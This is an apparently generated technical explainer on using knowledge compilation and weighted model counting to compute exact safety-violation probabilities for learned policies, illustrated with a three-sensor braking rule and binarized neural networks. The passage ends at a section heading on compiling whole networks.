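# Knowledge Compilation and Exact Safety Probabilities for Learned Policies

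## What is the exact probability that a policy is unsafe?

Knowledge compilation, a technique from logic and artificial intelligence, translates a logical formula into a circuit or diagram with a special structure. The translation can be slow, but it is done only once. Afterwards, questions that are hard to answer from the original formula, such as how many solutions it has, take time proportional to the size of the circuit. Some neural networks can be written as logical formulas. When such a network controls a machine, knowledge compilation can give the exact probability that the network breaks a safety rule, while testing would only estimate it.

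Such a probability has no meaning until someone fixes the controller, the rule, and a description of the world that supplies the controller's inputs.

### Policies, safety properties and environments

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to an action. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the expected reward. Reward is a poor way to ensure safety. A designer can penalize each collision, but Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that a penalty only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a limit on their probability.

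Designers therefore state a safety property separately, as a condition that the agent must never break. Some safety properties list unsafe actions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with laser sensors that must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Checking this requires only the policy and a range of sensor readings. Other safety properties list unsafe states, such as every state in which the robot has hit something. Whether the robot reaches one depends on how the world responds to its actions, so checking these properties also requires a model of the environment.

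The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over the next state. Labels mark the states that count as goals or hazards. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) illustrates the definition with a robot on a grid of six cells. When the robot tries to move east from one of the cells, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

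A Markov decision process on its own does not determine how likely a collision is, because it leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy fills that gap, only chance remains, and the result is a Markov chain: a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. This is the Markov chain that the policy induces. If the policy picks its actions at random, with probability π(a | s) for action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

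P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′),

where Tr(s, a, s′) is the environment's probability of reaching s′ after action a. In a small case that Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, work through, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, "up" leads to a certain neighbouring state with probability 0.2, and no other chosen action leads there. The chain therefore makes that move with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

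According to *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), the induced chain fully characterises the policy's observable behaviour, including the probabilities of all outcomes. Software builds the chain by starting in the initial state, querying the policy, adding the states that can follow, and repeating this until no new states appear. This requires only the policy's outputs, not knowledge of the network's internals. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same construction with a language model as the policy. In Gross and Spieker's version, the policy must act on the current state alone, and states and actions must be discrete.

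### An example with three sensors

A small example shows most of the distinctions that matter. A vehicle has an obstacle ahead, and three sensors, A, B and C, detect it independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The policy brakes if at least two sensors detect the obstacle. Otherwise it does not brake, which is the safety violation.

| A | B | C | Action | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
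| fires | fires | fires | brake | no |
| fires | fires | silent | brake | no |
| fires | silent | fires | brake | no |
| silent | fires | fires | brake | no |
| fires | silent | silent | continue | yes |
| silent | fires | silent | continue | yes |
| silent | silent | fires | continue | yes |
| silent | silent | silent | continue | yes |

The braking rule is a one-neuron network. Each sensor has the value 1 if it fires and 0 if it is silent, and the neuron signals the brake when the three values add up to at least 2. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, explain how to compile a neuron using almost the same function. Their neuron outputs 1 when A + B − C − 1 is at least zero, which is the braking rule with the third sensor's 0 and 1 swapped.

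### Existence, share and probability

Most verification tools for neural networks give a yes-or-no answer to whether any unsafe input exists. In the example the answer is yes, and any of the last four rows proves it. For a real network the question is hard to answer, and failing to find an unsafe input doesn't prove that none exists. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates verification, which proves that a system meets its specification, from falsification, which only searches for counterexamples.

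Asking whether a learned policy is ever unsafe is of limited use, because the answer is so often yes. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) collected 780 policies for steering a small wheeled robot, each with a success rate of at least 96% in training. They then used a verifier to search for sensor readings at which the robot could have turned away from an obstacle but drove into it. The verifier found such readings for 752 policies, including all 260 trained with one of the study's three learning algorithms. A faster, gradient-based search would have understated the problem, since it found 1,421 collision violations where the verifier found 2,126.

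When 752 policies all get the same verdict, it is of little help in choosing among them. A policy that fails on one reading in a million is labeled "unsafe", just like a policy that fails on one in ten. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) add that this outcome is unsurprising because training is a random process. Designers also usually claim that their system behaves well with high probability, which a single counterexample does not refute. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) raise a similar objection for policies with memory, which can differ greatly in how often they fail.

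A proof that no unsafe input exists is still valuable. It covers every input in the range, requires no assumptions about which inputs are likely, and holds even if an adversary picks them. When such a proof can be found, a probability adds nothing to it. The 28 robot policies that passed the collision tests therefore have a stronger guarantee than any small probability of being unsafe would provide.

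*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the number of unsafe inputs divided by the number of all inputs under consideration. Its running example is a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, which makes 10,201 possible input pairs. Of these, 8,951 violate the safety property, a rate of 87.7%. Finding out whether even one unsafe input exists is NP-complete, and the paper proves that counting them all is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. No known method is fast on all such problems.

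The share of unsafe inputs is the probability of a violation only if every input is equally likely. For the three sensors, four of the eight patterns are unsafe, but one half is a badly misleading estimate of the vehicle's violation probability. The sensors are fairly good, so the probability that all three are silent is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, while a plain count gives that pattern a probability of 1/8, the same as every other. The violation probability is the sum of the probabilities of the unsafe patterns, and weighted model counting is the general method for computing such sums on formulas. Baluta and colleagues note that their counts assume a uniform distribution, and they leave weights for other distributions to future research.

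A violation probability is thus always relative to a stated distribution of inputs. If the sensors' reliability changes, so does the probability, even though the policy and its unsafe patterns stay the same.

### One decision or many

So far, a violation has meant a single bad decision. Many applications instead need the probability that the agent ever reaches an unsafe state, or reaches one within h steps. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call these reachability and step-bounded reachability. Both are properties of the induced Markov chain, and probabilistic model checking computes them, usually by solving equations over the chain's states.

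The many-step probability can be much higher or lower than the one-step probability. Suppose each decision is unsafe with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and one unsafe decision is enough for a crash. Over 100 decisions, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But a vehicle that fails to brake at 50 metres may well get another reading at 40, in which case a crash requires several failures in a row. The many-step probability therefore depends on the environment as well as the policy.

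Gross and Spieker computed probabilities over many steps for trained networks. In a grid world where an agent has to dodge two moving obstacles, their policy collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84. In a simplified version of the video game *Crazy Climber*, the probability of ever colliding was 0 when the player always took the action that the network rated most probable, and 1 when the player sampled actions from the same network's probabilities. If a collision remains possible from every state that a finite chain can reach, one eventually happens with probability 1, however small the chance at each step. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the probability of a collision within h steps is therefore often more informative than the probability of ever colliding.

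A policy that makes good decisions on average must also be checked over many steps. In one of Gross's experiments, a language model edited a small policy network to match a set of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the edited policy broke a fuel-reserve requirement.

### Exact values, bounds and estimates

Whichever of these probabilities one is after, the answer can come with quite different guarantees.

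An exact probability accounts for every case, without sampling or simplifying the policy or the environment model. The three-sensor probability is exact in the strictest sense because it is a finite sum of products of known decimals. For Markov chains, the word is often used a little more loosely. Gross describes the model checker Storm as computing probabilities on the whole chain up to a small numerical error. This error is usually harmless, but it is not guaranteed to be small. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that a common stopping rule for value iteration, the standard method of successive approximation, can lead to arbitrarily wrong results. Researchers have since developed versions of value iteration that avoid this. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a 2020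 competition for tools like Storm that had separate tracks for different standards of correctness, from exact results to results that are close to the truth most of the time.

A sound bound is a pair of numbers that the true probability is guaranteed to lie between. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes one by cutting the input space into boxes and trying to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the boxes proved safe have a total probability of 0.90 and those proved unsafe have a total of 0.03, the violation probability is between 0.03 and 0.10. The gap of 0.07 is the total probability of the undecided boxes, and more computing time narrows it. If the upper end is already acceptable, the exact value may be unnecessary.

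An estimate with a stated confidence gives a weaker guarantee than an exact probability. For an error ε and a failure chance δ, it guarantees that the procedure lands within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, up to one result in twenty may be off by more than ε, with no way to tell which from the results. Budde and colleagues found that many tools err more often than their stated confidence allows, often because they rely on textbook approximations. The simplest textbook interval is especially misleading for safe systems, because it shrinks to the single point zero when a sample contains no violations.

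Whether ε is an absolute or a relative error also matters. Marzari and Marchesini allow a fixed absolute error, so with ε = 0.01 their guarantee can't be used to distinguish a violation rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. Baluta and colleagues guarantee a count within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count, which stays informative when violations are rare but requires a more elaborate method.

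Four families of methods produce these answers. Compilation turns the policy into a circuit and computes an exact probability from it, as Shi and colleagues did for small networks with 0/1 inputs and step-shaped activations. Bound propagation pushes whole sets of inputs through the network at once, as Li and colleagues do, while abstraction merges many states of the environment into one, and both give sound bounds. Approximate counting, the method of Baluta and colleagues, divides the solutions of a formula at random into small buckets, counts one bucket and multiplies by the number of buckets to estimate the total with a stated confidence. Sampling runs the policy many times and records how often it fails. It also gives an estimate with a stated confidence, and it works on networks far too large to compile.

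## How does compiling a formula make its probability easy to compute?

The vehicle with three sensors has only eight sensor patterns, so its violation probability is easy to find by listing the unsafe patterns and adding up their probabilities. With 100 sensors and a rule to brake when at least 50 of them fire, the list of unsafe patterns would have about 6 × 10²⁹ rows. A compiled diagram of the same rule has 2,550 decision nodes, and a single pass over them gives the same exact sum. Compilation rearranges the sum so that one calculation covers the part that several patterns have in common.

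### Weighted model counting

A propositional formula combines true-or-false variables using AND (∧), OR (∨) and NOT (¬). Continuous readings need other methods or must first be converted into such variables. A literal is a variable or its negation. In logic, a model of a formula is an assignment of true or false to all its variables that makes the formula true. Model counting means finding how many models a formula has.

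For the vehicle, let A mean that sensor A fires, and likewise for B and C. The vehicle fails to brake when no two sensors fire together:

φ = (¬A ∨ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (¬B ∨ ¬C).

This formula has four models, which are the four unsafe patterns. Weighted model counting attaches a weight w(ℓ) to every literal ℓ, multiplies the weights inside each model, and adds up the products:

WMC(φ, w) = Σ_{I ⊨ φ} ∏_{ℓ ∈ I} w(ℓ),

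where I runs over the models of φ, each written as a set of literals. Dubray (2025), in *Specialising Model Counting for Probabilistic Inference*, describes the usual setting for probabilities, in which the weights of a variable and its negation add up to 1. If the variables are independent, each product is then the probability of one pattern, and the sum is the probability that φ is true. With w(A) = 0.9, w(¬A) = 0.1 and so on for the other sensors, the four products are 0.054, 0.024, 0.014 and 0.006, and their sum is 0.098. If every weight is 1, the sum is the plain count, 4. If every weight is ½, it is the unweighted share, 4/8.

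Adding up the weights of the models one by one is impractical for large n, because n variables have 2ⁿ assignments and in the worst case nearly all of them are models. Salmani and Derkinderen (2026), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, explain that the ordinary laws of arithmetic can shorten the calculation. For example, two of the vehicle's four products are 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3. Their sum factors into 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.3), which is 0.02. Knowledge compilation looks for a good factoring of the whole sum by rewriting the logical formula before anyone has chosen the weights.

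### When AND means multiply and OR means add

In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) treat the common compiled forms as special cases of circuits in negation normal form. Such a circuit consists of AND and OR gates, and its inputs are literals (variables or their negations) or the constants true and false. Several gates may use the same subcircuit, and the size of the circuit is its number of wires. Every formula has such a circuit, so negation normal form alone makes nothing easier. Counting satisfying assignments becomes easy once the circuit also satisfies two restrictions, decomposability and determinism.

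Decomposability requires that the inputs of an AND gate have no variables in common. Suppose α and β are two such inputs. Any model a of α, joined to any model b of β, gives a model of α ∧ β, and every model of α ∧ β arises in this way exactly once. Its weight is w(a) · w(b). Therefore

WMC(α ∧ β) = Σₐ Σ_b w(a) · w(b) = (Σₐ w(a)) · (Σ_b w(b)) = WMC(α) · WMC(β).

The multiplication fails when the inputs share a variable. The formula A ∧ (A ∨ B) is true exactly when A is, so its probability is 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities of A and A ∨ B instead gives 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882.

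Determinism requires that no assignment makes two inputs of the same OR gate true. The inputs α and β then share no models, so WMC(α ∨ β) = WMC(α) + WMC(β). The formula A ∨ B violates this condition because both sensors may fire, and adding 0.9 and 0.8 gives an impossible probability of 1.7. The equivalent formula A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) satisfies it, so addition gives the correct probability, 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98.

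The calculation can be wrong unless the circuit is smooth, meaning that all inputs of each OR gate contain the same variables. In A ∨ (¬A ∧ B), the left input does not contain B. If every weight is 1, the calculation gives 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, but the formula has three models, because A alone covers two of them. Replacing A with A ∧ (B ∨ ¬B) makes the circuit smooth and gives the correct count, 2 + 1 = 3. When the two weights of each variable add up to 1, the missing factor is 1, so omitting it does not change the result. Darwiche and Marquis note that any circuit can be made smooth in polynomial time without losing the other two properties.

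A d-DNNF is a circuit in negation normal form that is deterministic and decomposable. We evaluate it by replacing each literal with its weight, each AND with multiplication and each OR with addition, then working upwards from the inputs. The calculation uses each wire once, so it takes time linear in the size of the circuit.

Decomposability alone is enough to check whether a circuit has a model, which is the yes-or-no question that most neural network verifiers answer. According to Darwiche and Marquis, the models of circuits that lack determinism can't be counted in polynomial time unless P = NP. Computing an exact probability therefore requires more structure than proving that some unsafe input exists.

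### The three-sensor diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) has both properties because it tests variables one at a time in a fixed order. A node that tests X leads to α if X is true and to β if X is false. As a circuit, the node is (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β). The OR gate is deterministic because X cannot be both true and false, and the AND gates are decomposable because nothing below the node tests X again. If X is true with probability p, the node's value is p times the value of α plus (1 − p) times the value of β.

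The vehicle's diagram has four decision nodes when the sensors are in the order A, B, C. The table lists the nodes starting with the lowest. A value of 1 marks a violation and 0 marks braking.

| Sensor tested | Sensors fired so far | If it fires | If it is silent | Violation probability from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | one | brake | violation | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| B | one | brake | test C | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
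| B | none | test C | violation | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 |
| A | none | test B, one fired | test B, none fired | 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.098 |

The vehicle's violation probability is therefore exactly 9.8%, about a fifth of the unweighted share.

The diagram tests C when exactly one of A and B has fired. The braking rule depends only on how many sensors have fired, so both cases can share one node. A tree without sharing would need five decision nodes instead of four, and the difference becomes enormous as the number of sensors grows. For the condition that at least k of n sensors fire, the diagram has k(n − k + 1) decision nodes, which is 2 × 2 = 4 for the vehicle and 50 × 51 = 2,550 for the rule with 100 sensors.

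### BDDs, SDDs and d-DNNF

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) branches on groups of variables instead of single ones. Instead of a variable order, it uses a tree that repeatedly divides the variables into two groups. For the vehicle, suppose the groups are {A, B} and {C}. There are three mutually exclusive cases for sensors A and B. If both fire, the vehicle brakes. If exactly one fires, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, there is a violation when C is silent. If neither fires, which has probability 0.02, there is a violation whatever C does. The total probability of a violation is 0.26 × 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.098, as before.

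BDDs are a special case of SDDs, and SDDs are a special case of d-DNNF. A more general form is never at a disadvantage in size, if one compares the smallest circuits that exist. Darwiche and Marquis make the comparison precise with the notion of succinctness: one form is at least as succinct as another if every circuit in the other form has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially larger. They show that d-DNNF is strictly more succinct than BDDs. Their map predates SDDs, but *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) establishes that for some functions the smallest BDD is exponentially larger than an SDD. (The O stands for "ordered"; the BDDs in this report are all ordered.)

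SDDs are strictly less succinct than d-DNNF, and even than structured d-DNNF, a restricted form that divides its variables according to a single tree, as an SDD does. Vinall-Smeeth (2024) proved in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* that some functions have a polynomial-size structured d-DNNF but no polynomial-size SDD. So the order, from most to least succinct, is d-DNNF, SDD, BDD.

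The price of a smaller circuit is that fewer operations on it are cheap, meaning that they take polynomial time.

| Operation | BDD | SDD | d-DNNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count models, compute a probability | cheap | cheap | cheap |
| Fix some variables to known values | cheap | cheap | cheap |
| Negate the circuit | cheap | cheap | left open by Darwiche and Marquis |
| Join two circuits with AND or OR | cheap, if both use the same order | cheap, if both use the same tree | not cheap unless P = NP |
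| Test whether two circuits are equivalent | cheap | cheap | only a randomized method |

For safety probabilities, the most important difference between BDDs and d-DNNFs is how easily circuits can be joined. A designer who has compiled a policy into a BDD can compile a new safety property in the same variable order and join the two. With d-DNNF, it is usually better to compile the policy and the property together as one formula. Even with BDDs, joining is practical only for a few circuits at a time, because each step can multiply the sizes. Negation matters less, because the probability of staying safe is 1 minus the violation probability. An equivalence test is useful for checking that a simplified policy still makes the same decision on every input.

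In practice, d-DNNF is often the easiest form to compile into. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) compiled many more formulas into d-DNNF than into BDDs or SDDs, and did so much faster. But a compiler does not always find the smallest circuit, so theorems about succinctness, which compare the smallest possible circuits, are a weak guide to what a particular compiler will produce. Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte (2026), in *Model Counting*, the report of an expert meeting, summarize work by Alexis de Colnet and Stefan Szeider on colouring the cells of a grid. De Colnet and Szeider chose the tree of variables to match the grid and obtained SDDs that were 95% to 99.98% smaller than the d-DNNFs from a standard compiler.

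### How compilers build the circuit

Most d-DNNF compilers take a formula in conjunctive normal form, which is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of literals. The vehicle's formula φ already has this form, with three clauses. The compiler searches through the assignments by choosing a variable, trying both values, and simplifying the clauses each time. It removes any clause that contains a true literal and deletes false literals from the other clauses. If a clause becomes empty, the branch has no models. If no clauses remain, every assignment of the remaining variables gives a model.

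Setting A to true in φ leaves the clauses ¬B, ¬C and ¬B ∨ ¬C. Setting B to true then empties the clause ¬B, while setting B to false leaves only ¬C. Setting A to false in φ instead leaves ¬B ∨ ¬C, and setting B to true then leaves ¬C again. The compiler has already solved this subproblem and cached the result, which it reuses.

Recording this search produces the four-node diagram from the previous example. Each choice of a variable becomes a decision node, each reuse of a stored result becomes a shared node, and each finished branch becomes a 0 or a 1. Huang and Darwiche (2011), in *The Language of Search*, prove the general correspondence between searches and diagrams. A search that always tests variables in the same order produces a BDD, while one that may use a different order on each branch produces a free BDD. Free BDDs are more succinct and still allow counting in polynomial time.

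With one more technique, splitting, the search can build circuits more general than decision diagrams. For example, setting x to false in (x ∨ a ∨ b) ∧ (x ∨ c ∨ d) leaves a ∨ b and c ∨ d, which share no variables. The compiler handles these two clauses separately and joins the results with a decomposable AND gate. Each clause has three models, so together they have 3 × 3 = 9, which the compiler can find without enumerating the combinations. Huang and Darwiche call the resulting circuits decision-DNNF, meaning d-DNNF in which every OR gate comes from a choice between the two values of a variable.

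Their correspondence also means that an exact model counter based on such a search is a compiler that doesn't keep its circuit. If a formula has no small decision-DNNF, no choice of variables can make the counter fast on it.

BDD packages traditionally work from the bottom up, building a small diagram for each part of a formula and joining the diagrams step by step. Huang and Darwiche point out that the intermediate diagrams can become too large to handle even when the final one would be small.

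Current programs add clause learning, which records the cause of a dead end as a new clause so that the search doesn't repeat the mistake. They also choose variables carefully. SharpSAT-TD, which Korhonen and Järvisalo (2023) describe in *SharpSAT-TD in Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023*, does this with a tree decomposition, a map of which variables occur together in clauses. The map helps to find variables whose removal breaks the formula into separate pieces. SharpSAT-TD won six first places in the unweighted and weighted tracks of the annual Model Counting Competition from 2021 to 2023. In *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, Fichte and Hecher (2025) report that seven to nine solvers took part and that their techniques were quite different.

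*A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists c2d, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD as the leading compilers to d-DNNF and introduces dkc, a distributed compiler that divides the assignments into mutually exclusive groups. Worker processes compile the groups separately with d4, and the results become the inputs of one large OR gate, which is deterministic because the groups do not overlap.

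With a limit of 900 seconds and 32 GiB of memory, d4 alone compiled 76 formulas from the 2025 competition. With one worker, dkc compiled only 69, because dividing the problem adds overhead. It compiled 83 with two workers and 113 with 127, so the extra 125 workers added only 30 formulas. On some formulas dkc was slower than d4 alone, probably because dividing the problem disrupted a variable order that would have produced a compact circuit.

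### What a compiled circuit can be used for

A compiler returns a circuit that supports many further queries, each in time linear in the circuit's size, whereas a model counter returns one number.

The simplest way to reuse the diagram is to change its weights. Suppose a better version of sensor C detects the obstacle with probability 0.95 instead of 0.7. The value of the lowest node falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the two nodes for B become 0.01 and 0.24, and the violation probability becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.033. The diagram stays the same because it encodes only the braking rule. Retraining a neural network changes the rule, so the new policy has to be compiled again.

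Computing a conditional probability takes two evaluations of the circuit. For example, to find how often sensor C was silent when a violation occurred, we set the weight of "C fires" to 0, keep the weight of "C is silent" at 0.3, and evaluate the circuit again. The result, 0.084, is the probability that C is silent and a violation occurs. Dividing it by 0.098, the probability of a violation, shows that C is silent in about 86% of violations. This calculation requires smoothness because the diagram doesn't test C when A and B are both silent. That path must still be multiplied by 0.3, since the two weights of C no longer add up to 1. Without that factor, the second evaluation would give 0.098 again, wrongly implying that C is silent in every violation.

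Derivatives show how sensitive the violation probability is to each weight. A second pass, this time from the root downwards, gives all of them at once. It first computes the probability of reaching each decision node: 1 for A, 0.9 and 0.1 for the two nodes that test B, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 for C. For each node, it then multiplies this probability by the difference between the values of the two branches, and adds up the results for nodes that test the same sensor:

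- Sensor A: 1 × (0.06 − 0.44) = −0.38
- Sensor B: 0.9 × (0 − 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.3 − 1) = −0.34
- Sensor C: 0.26 × (0 − 1) = −0.26

Making sensor A one percentage point more reliable therefore lowers the violation probability by 0.38 percentage points, the largest effect of the three sensors. But A has little room for improvement, so making it perfect would lower the violation probability only to 0.06, compared with 0.02 for a perfect sensor C.

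The same circuit can also generate unsafe inputs for testing, in proportion to their probabilities. A sampler starts at the root and chooses "A fires" with probability 0.054/0.098, or about 55%, which is that branch's share of the violation probability. It then continues down the circuit in the same way.

Xu and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on 200 formulas from practical applications. Ordinary d4 compiled 172 of them within its limits, and dkc compiled 181. They then ran 1,000 queries on each compiled circuit, including counts with some variables fixed and requests for random models. The average time per query was often less than a second. Keeping the circuit can take a great deal of memory and has little benefit for someone who needs only one probability. It is worthwhile when a designer wants to compare many sensor specifications or operating conditions for the same policy.

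### Sensors that fail together

The calculations so far assume that the sensors fail independently, but real sensors often share a cause of failure, such as fog. The standard way to describe such a dependence is a Bayesian network, a graph without cycles in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. The probability of a complete assignment is the product of one entry from each table.

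Suppose it is foggy 10% of the time and fog makes all three sensors less reliable. In the figures below, each sensor's overall reliability is unchanged.

| | Clear (0.9) | Fog (0.1) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| B fires | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| C fires | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Violation | 0.05375 | 0.72125 | 0.1205 |

The violation probability rises from 9.8% to 12.05%, although no sensor has become less reliable overall. The probability that all three are silent rises proportionally much more, from 0.6% to 2.85%. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal these increases.

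Weighted model counting attaches weights to single literals, so it has no direct place for a probability such as "A fires, given fog". The solution is to add variables. Let F mean fog, with weight 0.1 for F and 0.9 for ¬F. For sensor A, add a variable A_fog with weights 0.45 and 0.55, and a variable A_clear with weights 0.95 and 0.05. Then add the condition

A ↔ (F ∧ A_fog) ∨ (¬F ∧ A_clear),

and give both A and ¬A the weight 1. In fog, A takes the value of A_fog, and otherwise it takes the value of A_clear. The same construction works for B and C. All the variables with probabilities are now independent, and the dependence between the sensors has moved into the logic. Joined to φ, these conditions give a formula whose weighted model count is 0.1205.

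Other encodings keep the probabilities as constants in the circuit. Salmani and Derkinderen credit the general construction to Mark Chavira and Adnan Darwiche and give an example with two variables. The weather is cloudy with probability 0.5, and a sprinkler is on with probability 0.1 if it is cloudy and 0.5 if it is not. To find the probability that the sprinkler is off, they set the weight of "on" to 0 and the other literal weights to 1. The circuit then evaluates to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

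Dubray warns that added variables can introduce unwanted models, so that a program counts the same situation several times. This cannot happen in the fog formula, because F and the new variables fully determine what each sensor does. When an encoding leaves some added variables free, projected model counting avoids the problem by counting only the different assignments to a chosen set of variables. In Dubray's example, a formula with four variables has six models, but these contain only three different assignments to the two variables of interest.

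The tables can also become large, since a variable with k direct causes, each true or false, needs 2ᵏ rows. For a single common cause such as fog, it is simpler to keep the original formula, evaluate its four-node diagram once with the probabilities for clear weather and once with those for fog, and take the weighted average: 0.9 × 0.05375 + 0.1 × 0.72125 = 0.1205. With 20 separate causes, this would take about a million evaluations, so it is usually better to put the causes into the formula before compiling it.

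## How is a binarized network compiled?

Compilation starts from a logical formula, but training produces tables of weights. Converting the weights into a formula is difficult for most networks, because a neuron with arbitrary real weights can be a complicated function of its inputs. It is much easier for binarized networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or −1. Each neuron follows a rule like the vehicle's braking rule and outputs +1 when at least k of its n inputs match their weights. Engineers use these networks on small devices because they need little memory and run on fast bit operations.

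### Why each neuron is a counting rule

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, describe a binarized network as a chain of internal blocks followed by an output block. Each internal block has a linear layer, batch normalization and a sign function. Take one neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, all of them +1 or −1. The linear layer computes

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the bias b is a real number. Batch normalization, which makes training more stable, then rescales the result:

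y = α · (z − μ)/σ + γ.

Here μ is a mean, σ is a positive standard deviation, and α and γ are learned parameters. All four are constant once training ends. The sign function outputs +1 if y ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

The five real numbers b, α, μ, σ and γ seem out of place in a logical formula, but they affect the output only through the sign of y. If α is positive, y ≥ 0 holds exactly when

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T, where T = μ − b − γσ/α.

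Each product wᵢxᵢ is +1 if the input equals its weight and −1 if it does not. If m inputs equal their weights, the sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when

m ≥ k, where k = ⌈(n + T)/2⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Now read +1 as true and −1 as false. An input with weight +1 matches its weight when the literal xᵢ is true, and an input with weight −1 matches when ¬xᵢ is true. The neuron has become a cardinality constraint, the condition that at least k of n given literals are true. A negative α reverses the inequality, so the neuron counts mismatches instead and needs at least ⌈(n − T)/2⌉ of them. If α is zero, the output is constant.

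*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, includes a neuron that outputs +1 when −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2.7 ≥ 0. Here n = 3 and T = −2.7, so k = ⌈0.15⌉ = 1, and the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least one of ¬x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true. Any constant from 1 up to (but not including) 3 would give the same neuron, so the translation discards the exact constant without changing the output on any input. Once the weights are known, a neuron with n inputs can behave in only n + 2 ways, one for each k from 0 (always +1) to n + 1 (never +1).

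The vehicle's braking neuron has three weights of +1 and T = 0, so k = ⌈3/2⌉ = 2. This is the two-out-of-three sensor rule.

### A diagram for one neuron

We can decide whether at least k literals are true by going through them in order and counting the true and false ones separately. The binary decision diagram arranges these counts in a grid. The node in row i and column j is reached after i − 1 true literals and j − 1 false ones, so it tests literal number i + j − 1. If that literal is true, the path moves down one row, and if it is false, the path moves right one column. The path leaves the bottom of the grid once k literals are true, and the output is 1. It leaves the right side once too many literals are false for k to be true, and the output is 0.

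The grid has k rows and n − k + 1 columns, which is where the k(n − k + 1) decision nodes mentioned earlier come from. For the braking neuron it is two by two:

| | No sensor silent so far | One sensor silent so far |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor fired so far | test A | test B |
| One sensor fired so far | test B | test C |

These are the four nodes of the vehicle's diagram, except that an output of 1 now means braking instead of a violation. A negated literal needs no extra node, because the program swaps the two branches.

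Filling in the grid from the bottom right corner takes constant time per node, and even a neuron with 784 inputs and k = 392 needs only 154,056 decision nodes. In 0.06 seconds, Zhang and colleagues compiled the condition that at most 200 of 784 pixels differ from a given image. An older dynamic programming method took almost 19 minutes. Single neurons are therefore easy to compile, but combining them is difficult.

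### Choosing an action

The output block computes one score for each class, or for each action if the network is a policy, and picks the highest instead of applying a sign function. Logic can express that one score is higher than another, but it has no direct way to express "highest".

Compare the scores of brake and continue. Where the two actions have the same weight for an input, that input adds equally to both scores and drops out of the comparison. Suppose that D inputs remain, and that m of them match the weight for brake. Each match puts brake ahead by 2 and each mismatch puts it behind by 2, so brake leads by 4m − 2D before the biases. It wins when

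m ≥ D/2 + (b_continue − b_brake)/4,

which is again a cardinality constraint. Ties go to the action that comes first in the list, so a later action must win strictly. With s actions, an action is the network's choice when it wins all s − 1 of its comparisons, and the whole output block becomes s(s − 1) constraints.

### From neurons to a network

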